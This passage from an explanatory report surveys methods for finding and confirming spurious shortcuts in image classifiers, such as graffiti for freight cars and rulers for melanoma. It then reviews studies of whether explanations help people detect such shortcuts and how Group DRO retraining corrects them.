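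For each class, software chose ten of the 128 components with the most variation. A researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the object, the five training pictures with the highest contributions all contained that thing, and the heat maps mostly marked it. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained across 230 classes.

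Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained a feature but not the object. They sorted 9 million photographs by the component's contribution and built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 features. It includes graffiti without freight cars and plants without koalas. For each class, they used AUC to measure how well the network's predicted probability separated photographs of the object from photographs with only the feature. A network that ignored the feature should score close to 1.

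| Network | Training | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used for the search | ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | A larger ImageNet first | 0.910 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | A larger ImageNet first | 0.917 |

An average of 0.910 means a photograph with only the spurious feature still outranks a photograph of the object about 9% of the time. The larger version of ImageNet has separate classes for some of the features, such as bird feeders, which may explain part of the improvement. The researchers kept a photograph only if at least two of four networks mislabeled it, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary photographs cause such errors. This selection also makes the first network look especially bad, because it was one of the four.

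Real photographs avoid the rough edges that cutting and pasting leaves, and they show that a network can make the error on unedited images. But they don't isolate the feature. Many of the photographs found for the hummingbird component showed red flowers instead of feeders, so "bird feeder" was too narrow a name. Feeders often have parts that imitate flowers, and the network may have learned to respond to both.

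The method can miss a cue that appears in every training picture of a class, such as grass if all the cows in a collection stood on it. The cue doesn't vary within the class, so it goes into the constant and gets no component.

### Sparse autoencoders

Principal component analysis can't find more components than there are activations, and it forces them to be at right angles to each other. Networks may represent more concepts than that, by using overlapping combinations of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a much larger set. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms in vision-language models that look for hazards on construction sites, uses this form:

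$$z = \text{TopK}_k\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step turns the activations *h* into a longer list, *z*, and sets all but the *k* largest values to zero. The second adds up the directions of the remaining features to rebuild the activations. Training adjusts both sets of weights to make the rebuilt version as close as possible to the original:

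$$\min\; \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

In the construction study, *z* was four times as long as *h* and *k* was 32. A layer with 1,000 activations would get 4,000 features, of which at most 32 are active at once. Other versions replace the fixed limit with a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i |z_i|$, that grows with the size of the active features.

This objective rewards features that help rebuild the activations, whether or not the classifier uses them to compute its scores. To interpret a feature, a person has to look at the pictures that activate it most and decide what they have in common. With thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. The construction study therefore ranked its features on one set of data by how well they detected workers, excavators and other targets, then measured their performance on another set.

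*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows why recognising a feature isn't enough to establish that it causes a prediction. The researchers trained a ConvNeXt to identify types of aircraft, then trained a sparse autoencoder on its late-layer activations for each image patch. When they blurred the parts of a picture where selected features were active, the evidence for the predicted aircraft fell more than when they blurred random parts. But when they suppressed the features themselves in the activations, the effects were much smaller and no prediction changed.

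The features had therefore identified parts of the picture that mattered, but no single feature determined the outcome. Other features probably contained much of the same information. Blurring a region also removes everything else in it, so it can't show that the classifier used the property someone named the feature after.

### Searching a network's neurons

Another approach skips the new features and labels the network's own neurons, the individual positions in a layer's activations. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automated this with CLIP, which converts pictures and text into lists of numbers that software can compare. For each neuron, software collects the pictures that activate it most and crops them to the relevant part. It then runs the crops through CLIP and averages the results into a single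 vector, $v_k$. A search for a word such as "watermark" ranks neurons by

$$\cos(t, v_k) - \cos(t_0, v_k)$$

where *t* is CLIP's vector for the word and $t_0$ its vector for an empty text. A separate calculation, based on relevance propagation, estimates how much each neuron contributes to a class.

Such a search is very fast, but it still tests for a concept someone has named. The method discovers something new when a neuron matters to a class but matches none of the auditor's words. Dreyer and colleagues found three such neurons for the class "ox" in a ResNet-50. They looked at the pictures that activated these neurons and found that they responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. The network also used carts and wheels to recognise oxen.

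They tested these cues with artificial pictures that contained no ox. The network's "ox" score easily separated real ox pictures from pictures with only a person, a palm tree or a cart, with an AUC above 0.98. When a picture combined all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five labels more than half the time. An auditor who tested one cue at a time would have seen little cause for concern.

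The researchers audited 26 more ImageNet classes and found neurons for spurious or background features in every one, including snow for "shovel". The snow neuron fits the explanation that the astronaut resembled someone dressed to clear snow. However, the count depends on which concepts people list as valid, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated things can match the list poorly without representing a shortcut.

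The researchers also studied a network trained to tell melanoma from other skin conditions. Using a version of CLIP trained on skin pictures, they listed both the signs dermatologists look for and irrelevant features they suspected might influence the network. Some neurons matched valid signs, such as a blue-white veil over the mole. Others responded to red skin and blue plasters, which the network treated as strong evidence for "other". Neurons for measurement scales contributed slightly more to "melanoma", which gives some support to the popular story about classifiers linking rulers to melanoma, though only for this network.

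To confirm the findings, the researchers removed 40 of the layer's 512 neurons, then pasted rulers and plasters from other photographs into clean pictures or tinted the skin red. Removing the neurons made the network only slightly less sensitive to these changes. The red tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma pictures by more than 20%, so colour can't have affected the score only through the labelled neurons. Retraining worked better as a repair.

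The result for the tint is also puzzling. If the network treats red skin as evidence against melanoma, a tint should make it more likely to answer "other", which would raise accuracy on these pictures. Perhaps an artificial tint over the whole picture doesn't resemble the red skin in the training data. The result confirms that the network is sensitive to colour, but not that the red-skin neurons work as their labels suggest.

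### Flagging shortcuts by rule

In all these methods, a person decides which patterns are suspicious. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) tried to automate that decision for vision transformers. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but imitates part of the calculation in each layer instead of rebuilding one layer's activations. Its weights describe how strongly a feature in one layer feeds into a feature in a later layer, and these connections together form a concept circuit.

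Large weights can also link features that are hardly ever active together. The researchers therefore multiplied each weight by how often both features are active:

$$\hat{w}_{s \to t} = P(s \text{ and } t \text{ both active}) \times w_{s \to t}$$

To find shortcuts, they picked a feature that strongly influences a class and examined the features that feed into it. They also measured how often each pair was active together in pictures of that class from three collections. The rule sorts the earlier features as follows:

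| Connection to the class's feature | Active together | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Often | Causal |
| Strong | Rarely | Spurious |
| Weak | Often | Shared by many classes, so not useful for telling them apart |

The researchers report results for two classes. The rule flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found. This agreement is encouraging, but two known cases are too few to estimate reliably how many shortcuts the rule misses or how often it flags a legitimate feature.

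The rule also misclassifies the kind of shortcut this report began with. If 95% of cows stand on grass in every collection, a grass feature will usually be active together with the cow feature. If the network relies on grass, the connection is also strong, so the rule classifies grass as causal. The rule could also classify a real but rarely visible part of an animal as spurious. Combining three collections helps only if they don't share a bias.

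Chen and colleagues tested the circuits across 50 ImageNet classes by replacing the ten most important features for each class with their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, and the accuracy of a transformer trained on ImageNet labels fell from 70% to 44%. DINO, which learned from pictures without labels, dropped less, from 76% to 62%. Removing random features changed accuracy by 3 to 6 points. Choosing features by the unadjusted weights, or by how often they were active together, also had less effect than choosing them by the combined measure.

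This is good evidence that the circuits contain features the networks use, but it doesn't test whether any particular shortcut was identified correctly. The researchers acknowledge that people still have to interpret the concepts, and that the circuits don't fully capture cause and effect. The rule can reduce the number of features to check, but someone has to look at a flagged feature's pictures to learn that it represents graffiti.

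### Which sets of concepts are enough

Erasing concepts one at a time can miss those that substitute for each other, like the two copies of a tag in the earlier horse example. Suppose a network labels a picture "ship" if it detects either a hull or both sea and a harbour. In a picture with all three, erasing any one of them doesn't change the label.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for sets of concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that is enough to keep the prediction when software erases all the other concepts. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. For a set *X* and an original prediction *k*, the two conditions are

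$$f(\text{keep } X,\ \text{erase the rest}) = k \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(\text{erase } X,\ \text{keep the rest}) \neq k$$

In the ship example, the abductive explanations are {hull} and {sea, harbour}. Either is enough to produce the answer, so a contrastive explanation must include a concept from each, which gives {hull, sea} and {hull, harbour}.

The researchers describe each concept with short captions, which CLIP turns into a direction. They use linear maps to move between CLIP's activations and those of the network under test. Strictly, a set of concepts is sufficient only if the prediction stays the same under every possible combination of the other concepts. With 150 concepts, there are too many combinations to check, so the researchers assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. Each set then needs only one check. Their experiments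 give some support to this assumption, but it will fail if the presence of a concept makes the class less likely.

The researchers tested five networks on everyday objects and satellite pictures. For some correctly labelled pictures, the concept "harbour" alone was enough for a network to answer "ship", and "forest" alone was enough for "deer". Each picture could have hundreds or thousands of explanations, but ten or fewer usually covered all the pictures in a group that the network had treated the same way. Explanations with one or two concepts tended to apply to more pictures than longer explanations did. The most common explanations stayed fairly stable when the researchers split a group in half and analysed each half separately.

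Stable explanations can still be wrong. The most common explanations for satellite pictures of annual crops included "fairy" and "coal", and one for ships combined boat, sausage, wreck and sea. Canizales and colleagues suggest that poor maps between CLIP and a network may account for some of the differences in plausibility between networks. But these examples came from CLIP itself, so poor maps can't be the whole problem. A concept's direction may overlap with the direction of something visible in the picture.

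"Harbour" is also enough only in combination with whatever the vocabulary doesn't cover, because the researchers' own erasure method changes the activations only along the vocabulary's directions and leaves the rest in place. The vocabularies held 150 to 300 concepts, chosen in advance, and a cue outside them can't appear in an explanation. The method is therefore a very broad search through named concepts, and is useful as a second step after a more open-ended search. A person still has to choose the vocabulary and judge which concepts are relevant. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro judge relevance, and an auditor would need to check its judgments.

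### Confirming that a concept drives the output

An auditor can remove a discovered concept from the activations or from the picture. She should do both if she can, because the results may differ. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has found a feature that is most active on graffiti. The auditor tests it on 100 photographs of freight cars with graffiti and 100 of bare walls. These are her (invented) results:

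| Test | Labelled "freight car" |
|---|---|
| Freight cars, unchanged | 92 |
| Graffiti feature set to its average value | 90 |
| Random feature of similar strength set to its average | 91 |
| Graffiti painted over | 70 |
| Equal area elsewhere on the car painted over | 88 |
| Bare walls, with plain paint added | 1 |
| The same walls, with graffiti added | 35 |

Painting over the graffiti eliminates 18 more correct answers than painting over another part of the car, and adding graffiti to walls produces 34 more false answers than adding plain paint. The network clearly relies on graffiti, but switching off the graffiti feature has almost no effect. As with the aircraft features and the skin-cancer neurons, other parts of the network probably carry the same information. An auditor who tested only the feature would have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't rely on graffiti.

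If switching off the feature instead changes many answers but painting over the graffiti doesn't, the feature matters but its name is probably wrong. The feature may respond to bright colours, or to the flat metal sides that people tend to paint on. The auditor should then look for pictures without graffiti among those that activate it.

Replacing a feature's activation with its average value is usually better than replacing it with zero, because zero may create a combination of activations that the network doesn't normally produce. Removing a random feature serves as a control. In the tests of concept circuits, removing random features even raised CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 66%.

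If removing features one at a time has no effect, the auditor should remove related features together and insert suspected cues in combination, as the ox pictures illustrate. She should also run these tests on pictures that were not used to find the features. A search through thousands of features will find some that seem to matter in one set of pictures by chance, and she can use new pictures to rule them out.

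## Whether explanations reveal an unsuspected shortcut

The researchers who found the copyright tag, the bird feeders and the palm trees were mostly testing their own methods. An auditor needs to know whether she would notice a shortcut that nobody has warned her about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts in networks, and the explanations mostly failed to reveal them. Some other studies had better results, largely because the shortcut was easy to see or the test supplied information that an auditor wouldn't have.

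### Networks with a planted shortcut

Adebayo's team used X-rays of children's hands that show bone maturity, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They altered the training images of one class at a time. In one version of the hand data, they pasted a hospital's tag, "MGH", onto the X-rays in the "pre-puberty" class. In other versions, they added a pair of vertical stripes or blurred the background.

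To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. If *j* is the class linked to the signal, the score is

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with signal}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

If adding the tag to 100 such X-rays changes 90 of the answers to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a network as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals, and as flawed if its score was above 0.85. Few real shortcuts are likely to be that strong. The Fisher vector model, for instance, recognised many horses without the copyright tag. A method that misses the planted shortcuts would probably miss weaker ones too.

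### What the heat maps marked

The researchers compared heat maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, on which 1 means identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They calculated three main scores:

- **Known-signal detection** compares the flawed network's map of a picture containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal.
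- **Cause for concern** compares the flawed network's maps with the sound network's on pictures without the signal. If the maps look alike, nothing in them will alert an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.
- **False alarm** compares the two networks' maps on pictures with the signal. If these look alike, an auditor may accuse a sound network of using a shortcut.

These are the results for the hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

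| Score | Better if | Tag, three other gradient methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, three other gradient methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | High | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Low | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Low | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The flawed network's maps marked the tag fairly well when it was in the picture. They failed to reveal the blur, even though the researchers knew it was there. Adebayo and colleagues call the blur "non-visible", although people can see a blurred background if they think to look for it. Like sharpness or scanner settings, blur has no single spot for a map to mark.

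The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Three of the methods scored below 0.4 for the tag, so the two networks' maps looked different. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps wouldn't reveal an unknown tag. They are probably right, because an auditor has no sound copy of the network to compare with, and a map of an untagged hand can't highlight a tag. But the scores alone don't establish this, because two sound networks may also produce different maps. Comparing two sound networks would have shown how much difference to expect.

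The maps also gave false alarms. The sound network's maps partly matched the ideal map of the tag (0.46 to 0.61), although adding the tag hardly ever changed that network's predictions. An auditor who sees a highlighted tag should therefore remove it and check whether the prediction changes before reporting a shortcut.

### Named concepts and influential pictures

TCAV measures whether a named concept raises a class score. The researchers tested it with the planted signals and with six parts of the hand and wrist that radiologists use to judge bone age. When the concept matched the planted signal, the scores distinguished flawed networks from sound ones for the tag and the stripes, but not for the blur. The scores for the anatomical concepts did not differ significantly between the two kinds of network. An auditor who tested only these concepts would have seen nothing unusual, even though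 a tag could change almost any answer to "pre-puberty". TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps.

Concept discovery might have found the tag without a user specifying it, so Adebayo's team also examined the first step of ACE, which cuts pictures into segments. The segmentation software isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. This result may not apply to CRAFT, which uses crops instead of segments.

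The team also tried influence functions, which rank the training pictures by how much each affects the network's loss on a chosen picture. If the auditor chooses an X-ray with a tag, more tagged X-rays appear at the top of a flawed network's list. But she has to pick a tagged X-ray and then notice what the top pictures have in common. A common quality check for these rankings measures the share of top pictures that belong to the same class as the chosen one. This share rises in flawed networks, so the check could even wrongly reassure her.

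### Two hundred people rate a dog classifier

Adebayo's team then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About a quarter of them were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, another quarter knew the subject well, and the rest had little or no familiarity with it. The researchers told a randomly chosen group about the possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. These are the median ratings:

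| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Flawed network, not told | Sound network, told | Flawed network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the flawed network. After a warning, only people who saw TCAV scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2, and a warning without explanations didn't help. Adebayo and colleagues found the benefit of TCAV scores only for visible signals.

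Explanations did have some effect, though. Among participants who received no warning, the flawed network's median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with any type of explanation. Influential pictures lowered the sound network's rating just as much, so they seem to have made people more doubtful in general. With heat maps or TCAV, the flawed network scored one point below the sound one. Warned participants who saw TCAV rated both networks a point lower than unwarned participants did, which left the same gap, so the warning may have made them stricter without making them better at telling the networks apart.

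A rating also depends on how much people mind a fault they have noticed. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in pilot studies judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images of birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. The heat maps clearly marked the backgrounds, but people didn't reject this network as firmly as they rejected networks with other faults.

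### Evidence that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut even if people can't see it. They replaced the human judge with a detector, a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a flawed network or a sound one. In theory, the detector's lowest possible loss is

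$$\ell = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different the two sets of explanations are. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. The loss was hard to estimate in practice, so the researchers used the detector's accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%.

For each shortcut, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks to recognise simple shapes. The detector learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, and the researchers tested it on the other 30. The shortcuts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and faint noise over the whole picture:

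| Shape collection and shortcut | Heat maps | Influential training pictures | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

The detector did better than guessing in every test. On 3dshapes, it was at least 98% accurate even with heat maps of pictures that lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class. People can't see anything suspicious in those maps. Learning a shortcut evidently also changes how a network processes pictures without the signal.

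Extracted concepts did worst in five of the six tests, partly because they contain much less information than a heat map. Even an ideal concept method would have reached only 75% in the researchers' simulation. For a picture without the signal, it would correctly show that the signal is absent, which reveals nothing about the network.

This reply doesn't give auditors a usable test, because the detector learned from dozens of networks with the same shortcut it later had to detect. An auditor who could build such a collection would already know what to look for. It would be more convincing if a detector trained on squares could recognise a network that relied on stripes. Real photographs also vary far more than these shapes.

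A simulation by Cardozo and colleagues provides a stronger argument against Adebayo's scores. Heat maps of pure noise scored 0.996 for cause for concern and ideal maps scored 0.991, so the score couldn't distinguish useful maps from useless ones. Adebayo's team, however, had measured almost no similarity between random images, which suggests that the score depends heavily on how researchers prepare the maps.

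### A shortcut in plain view

Heat maps are better at revealing a shortcut when it appears in the image and the researchers know where it is. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area to the training X-rays with the condition, varying the share they altered from 0% to 100%. They altered the test X-rays in the same proportion, so the AUC rose as the networks relied more on the added signal.

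The researchers measured how many of the altered pixels were among the 10% that each map marked most strongly. They also checked whether the map changed in cases where adding the signal changed the prediction. SHAP did best among the methods for existing networks. It hides many combinations of regions to estimate how much each one contributes. It was excellent at finding the tag, probably because one region could cover the whole tag, but it did poorly on the thin lines. Guided backpropagation marked the signal about equally whether or not the network relied on it, which fits its high false-alarm score in Adebayo's study.

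Attri-Net, a network designed to be interpretable, had the most balanced results and was the only method to mark the lines in a way people could easily understand. Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty behaviour. But they tested only X-rays on which the signal had changed the prediction, and an auditor who doesn't know about the signal can't select those X-rays. The study also had no human participants.

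Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, did test people who hadn't been told about the shortcut. They recruited 1,150 participants online and measured how well explanations taught them to predict a network's answers. Each participant studied five pictures with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without explanations, and repeated this twice. The researchers divided the accuracy of those who had studied explanations by the accuracy of those who had not:

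$$\text{Utility} = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{studied with explanations})}{P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{studied without explanations})}$$

A utility above 1 means the explanations helped. One task repeated the husky and wolf demonstration, with a network that relied on the background. In another, people had to learn how a network distinguished two families of leaves. The third used a standard ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Fel and colleagues later ran the same tests with CRAFT and ACE:

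| Explanation | Husky and wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

With CRAFT, people correctly predicted the husky and wolf network's answers about 94% of the time, compared with 62% without explanations. This is the best evidence here that discovered concepts can help laypeople understand a shortcut nobody has described to them. SmoothGrad also helped, although it hadn't led Adebayo's participants to reject a flawed network.

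However, the task was much easier than a real audit. The researchers chose the pictures so that half of the network's answers were wrong, which gave people many clues that it wasn't relying on the animal. Every picture also had a background that the explanation could mark. An auditor usually sees few mistakes, and the pictures she examines may not contain the cue. Predicting a network's answers also differs from deciding whether to use it.

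Colin and colleagues also compared utility with faithfulness, a common measure of how much the class score falls when software removes the pixels a map marks as important. More faithful maps weren't more useful to people, and may have been slightly less useful. A vendor's high faithfulness score is therefore poor evidence that the maps will help an auditor find a shortcut.

### Several properties in one place

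None of the explanations helped with the foxes. Colin's team argues that heat maps failed because they don't show which property of a region matters, such as the shape of a fox's ears. This is plausible, and across the three tasks the maps were less useful when the regions they marked in the two classes looked more alike. But CRAFT, which is meant to show what the network responds to, also failed. Its concepts may have been too coarse, or the network's mistakes may not have followed any rule that people could learn from a few pictures.

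Sixt and colleagues designed a harder test using generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. Peekies were also more often blue and made of cubes, while Stretchies were more often red and made of rounder blocks. The network trained to tell them apart relied mainly on the legs, but also on colour and, to a lesser extent, block shape. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so highlighting a region doesn't show which of the two the network used.

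The researchers randomly assigned 240 people to one of three kinds of explanation and asked which of five properties mattered to the network. One group saw a plain grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's score. Another saw rows of pictures that software had gradually altered to change the score (counterfactuals). The third saw automatically discovered concepts, with the relevant regions highlighted. After the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task, 192 remained:

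| Explanation | All five properties | Colour, which mattered | Background, which didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted grid | 80.8% correct | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Discovered concepts | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the concepts misled people. About four in five of those who saw them thought the background mattered, and two in three thought colour didn't. Many expected the software to highlight a relevant property completely and in every picture. When it highlighted the whole animal, they couldn't tell whether the reason was colour, shape or pose.

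In all three groups, people who looked for a rule without exceptions also tended to miss the colour bias, because some blue animals were Stretchies. An auditor should expect a shortcut to have exceptions. Counterfactuals helped more people find the colour bias, but the software also changed the background very slightly, which some participants took as evidence that the background mattered.

Concept quality may partly explain why this result differs from CRAFT's success with huskies. Sixt's team split the activations differently, and the concepts they showed were only weakly correlated with the network's score. The snow in the husky images was also separate from the animal, so people could recognise it in a crop. The sorted grid did far better than the concepts and needs only the network's scores, so an auditor should look at one before trying a more elaborate method.

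### One picture or a whole class

An explanation of one picture can reveal a cue only if that picture contains it or the network's map looks odd without it. An explanation of a whole class can show the cue directly. *Attri-Net* (2024) demonstrates this with the interpretable network from Sun's comparison. That network stores a typical pattern for each condition. The researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to training X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, and the text was clearly legible in the pattern for an enlarged heart. It was also faintly visible in the pattern for fluid in the lungs, although they hadn't added it to that class. They suggest this happened because the two conditions often occur together.

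A reader could spot this text without being told about it, but the researchers knew it was there. A blur or a difference between scanners would be much harder to recognise in such a pattern. The method also requires a developer to build the network this way from the start, so it can't explain a classifier that a hospital has already bought.

Generated pictures can also suggest cues that nobody planted. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) used a model called DiffChest to generate X-rays that illustrate what it associates with a condition. These pictures contained signs of treatment, such as breathing tubes. When people checked 30 real X-rays for one such sign, they found it in about 94%. This confirms that the link exists in the data, but doesn't show that a diagnostic network uses it.

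*Auditing Sybil* (2026) examined Sybil, a network that estimates a patient's risk of lung cancer from chest scans. In one patient with a benign result, half of the predicted risk came from two heart-monitoring electrodes outside the body. In another scan, the most influential region contained what looked like the metal snaps of a hospital gown. The network also seemed to treat part of a patient's chin as a benign growth, which lowered the predicted risk.

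Maps work best on cues like these, which were small, visible and clearly in the wrong place. The researchers suggest that Sybil links electrodes with serious illness, but the examples alone don't establish this or show how often electrodes change a prediction. The auditors were also specialists with full access to the network. Adebayo's ratings come from a much more varied group, so we can't tell from them how such specialists would have done with the planted tag.

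Tools that combine evidence from many pictures could reduce the work, but they still need people who can recognise a medical shortcut. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) adds partly automated steps to a process for finding and correcting shortcuts, and notes that such work often requires a lot of labelling by experts.

### Doctors and a biased model

Some developers offer doctors explanations of a model's predictions, hoping the doctors will notice when the model is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According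 to The Hospitalist, 226 participants saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 saw only the predictions.

Without AI, the participants' accuracy was 73%. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. Deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations didn't prevent the drop. One of the biased models tended to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that this model's heat maps marked irrelevant features such as low bone density.

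Doctors know that thin bones aren't a sign of pneumonia, but they can't tell from a mark over a bone that the model is responding to age. They would have to infer this from several patients, and each participant saw only three predictions from biased models. Participants were also trying to diagnose a patient rather than audit a model. The study used written cases, so it doesn't measure what would happen on a ward, where doctors have more information but often less time.

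Explanations don't seem to add much when the model is sound, either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The gain from the heat map wasn't statistically significant, and practice may have contributed to it because the surgeons saw the heat maps last. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

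Doctors may still like the explanations. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians used AI to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. They found the support useful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their diagnoses. A preference for agreement is a problem when explanations are meant to expose errors, because the most valuable explanation in an audit is one that conflicts with what the doctor expects.

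## Correcting the classifier and checking the correction

Once an audit has confirmed that a classifier relies on a shortcut, the developer can retrain the classifier, suppress the shortcut concept in its activations, or replace it with a model that predicts from named concepts. Blocking a label, as Google did with "gorilla", changes only what users see. The three corrections often reduce reliance on the known shortcut, but they can increase errors caused by another shortcut.

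### Training for the worst group

If the shortcut is a tag in one corner, the developer can cut it out of every picture and retrain. Grass is harder to remove, but the developer can collect more pictures of cows on sand, or give the few available ones more weight in training. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) does this with little compute by retraining only the network's last layer on balanced groups.

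Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead changes what training tries to achieve. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define its objective as

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *g* for a group such as cows on sand, and ℓ for the loss on one picture. Training adjusts the weights to make the highest group loss as low as possible.

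Suppose a rule based on the ground has a loss of 0.02 on the 95% of pictures with the usual background and 3.0 on the rest, while a rule based on the animal has a loss of 0.20 on every picture. The average loss is about 0.17 for the ground rule and 0.20 for the animal rule, so ordinary training produces the ground rule. Group DRO selects the animal rule because its worst group loss is 0.20, compared with 3.0 for the ground rule.

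Sagawa's team tested this on Waterbirds, where only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land, and on CelebA, where the rare group is blond men:

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
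| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Without a strong penalty, Group DRO made no difference on CelebA, because the network had memorised nearly all its training pictures. Every group's training loss was then close to zero, so there was almost nothing left for Group DRO to reduce. A strong penalty or a short training run prevents memorisation, so the network must learn a rule that also works for the rare group.

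Group DRO is a good choice when the developer knows the shortcut and has enough exceptions to it. However, someone must label every training picture with its group, and CelebA has 162,770 training pictures.

### Retraining on counterexamples

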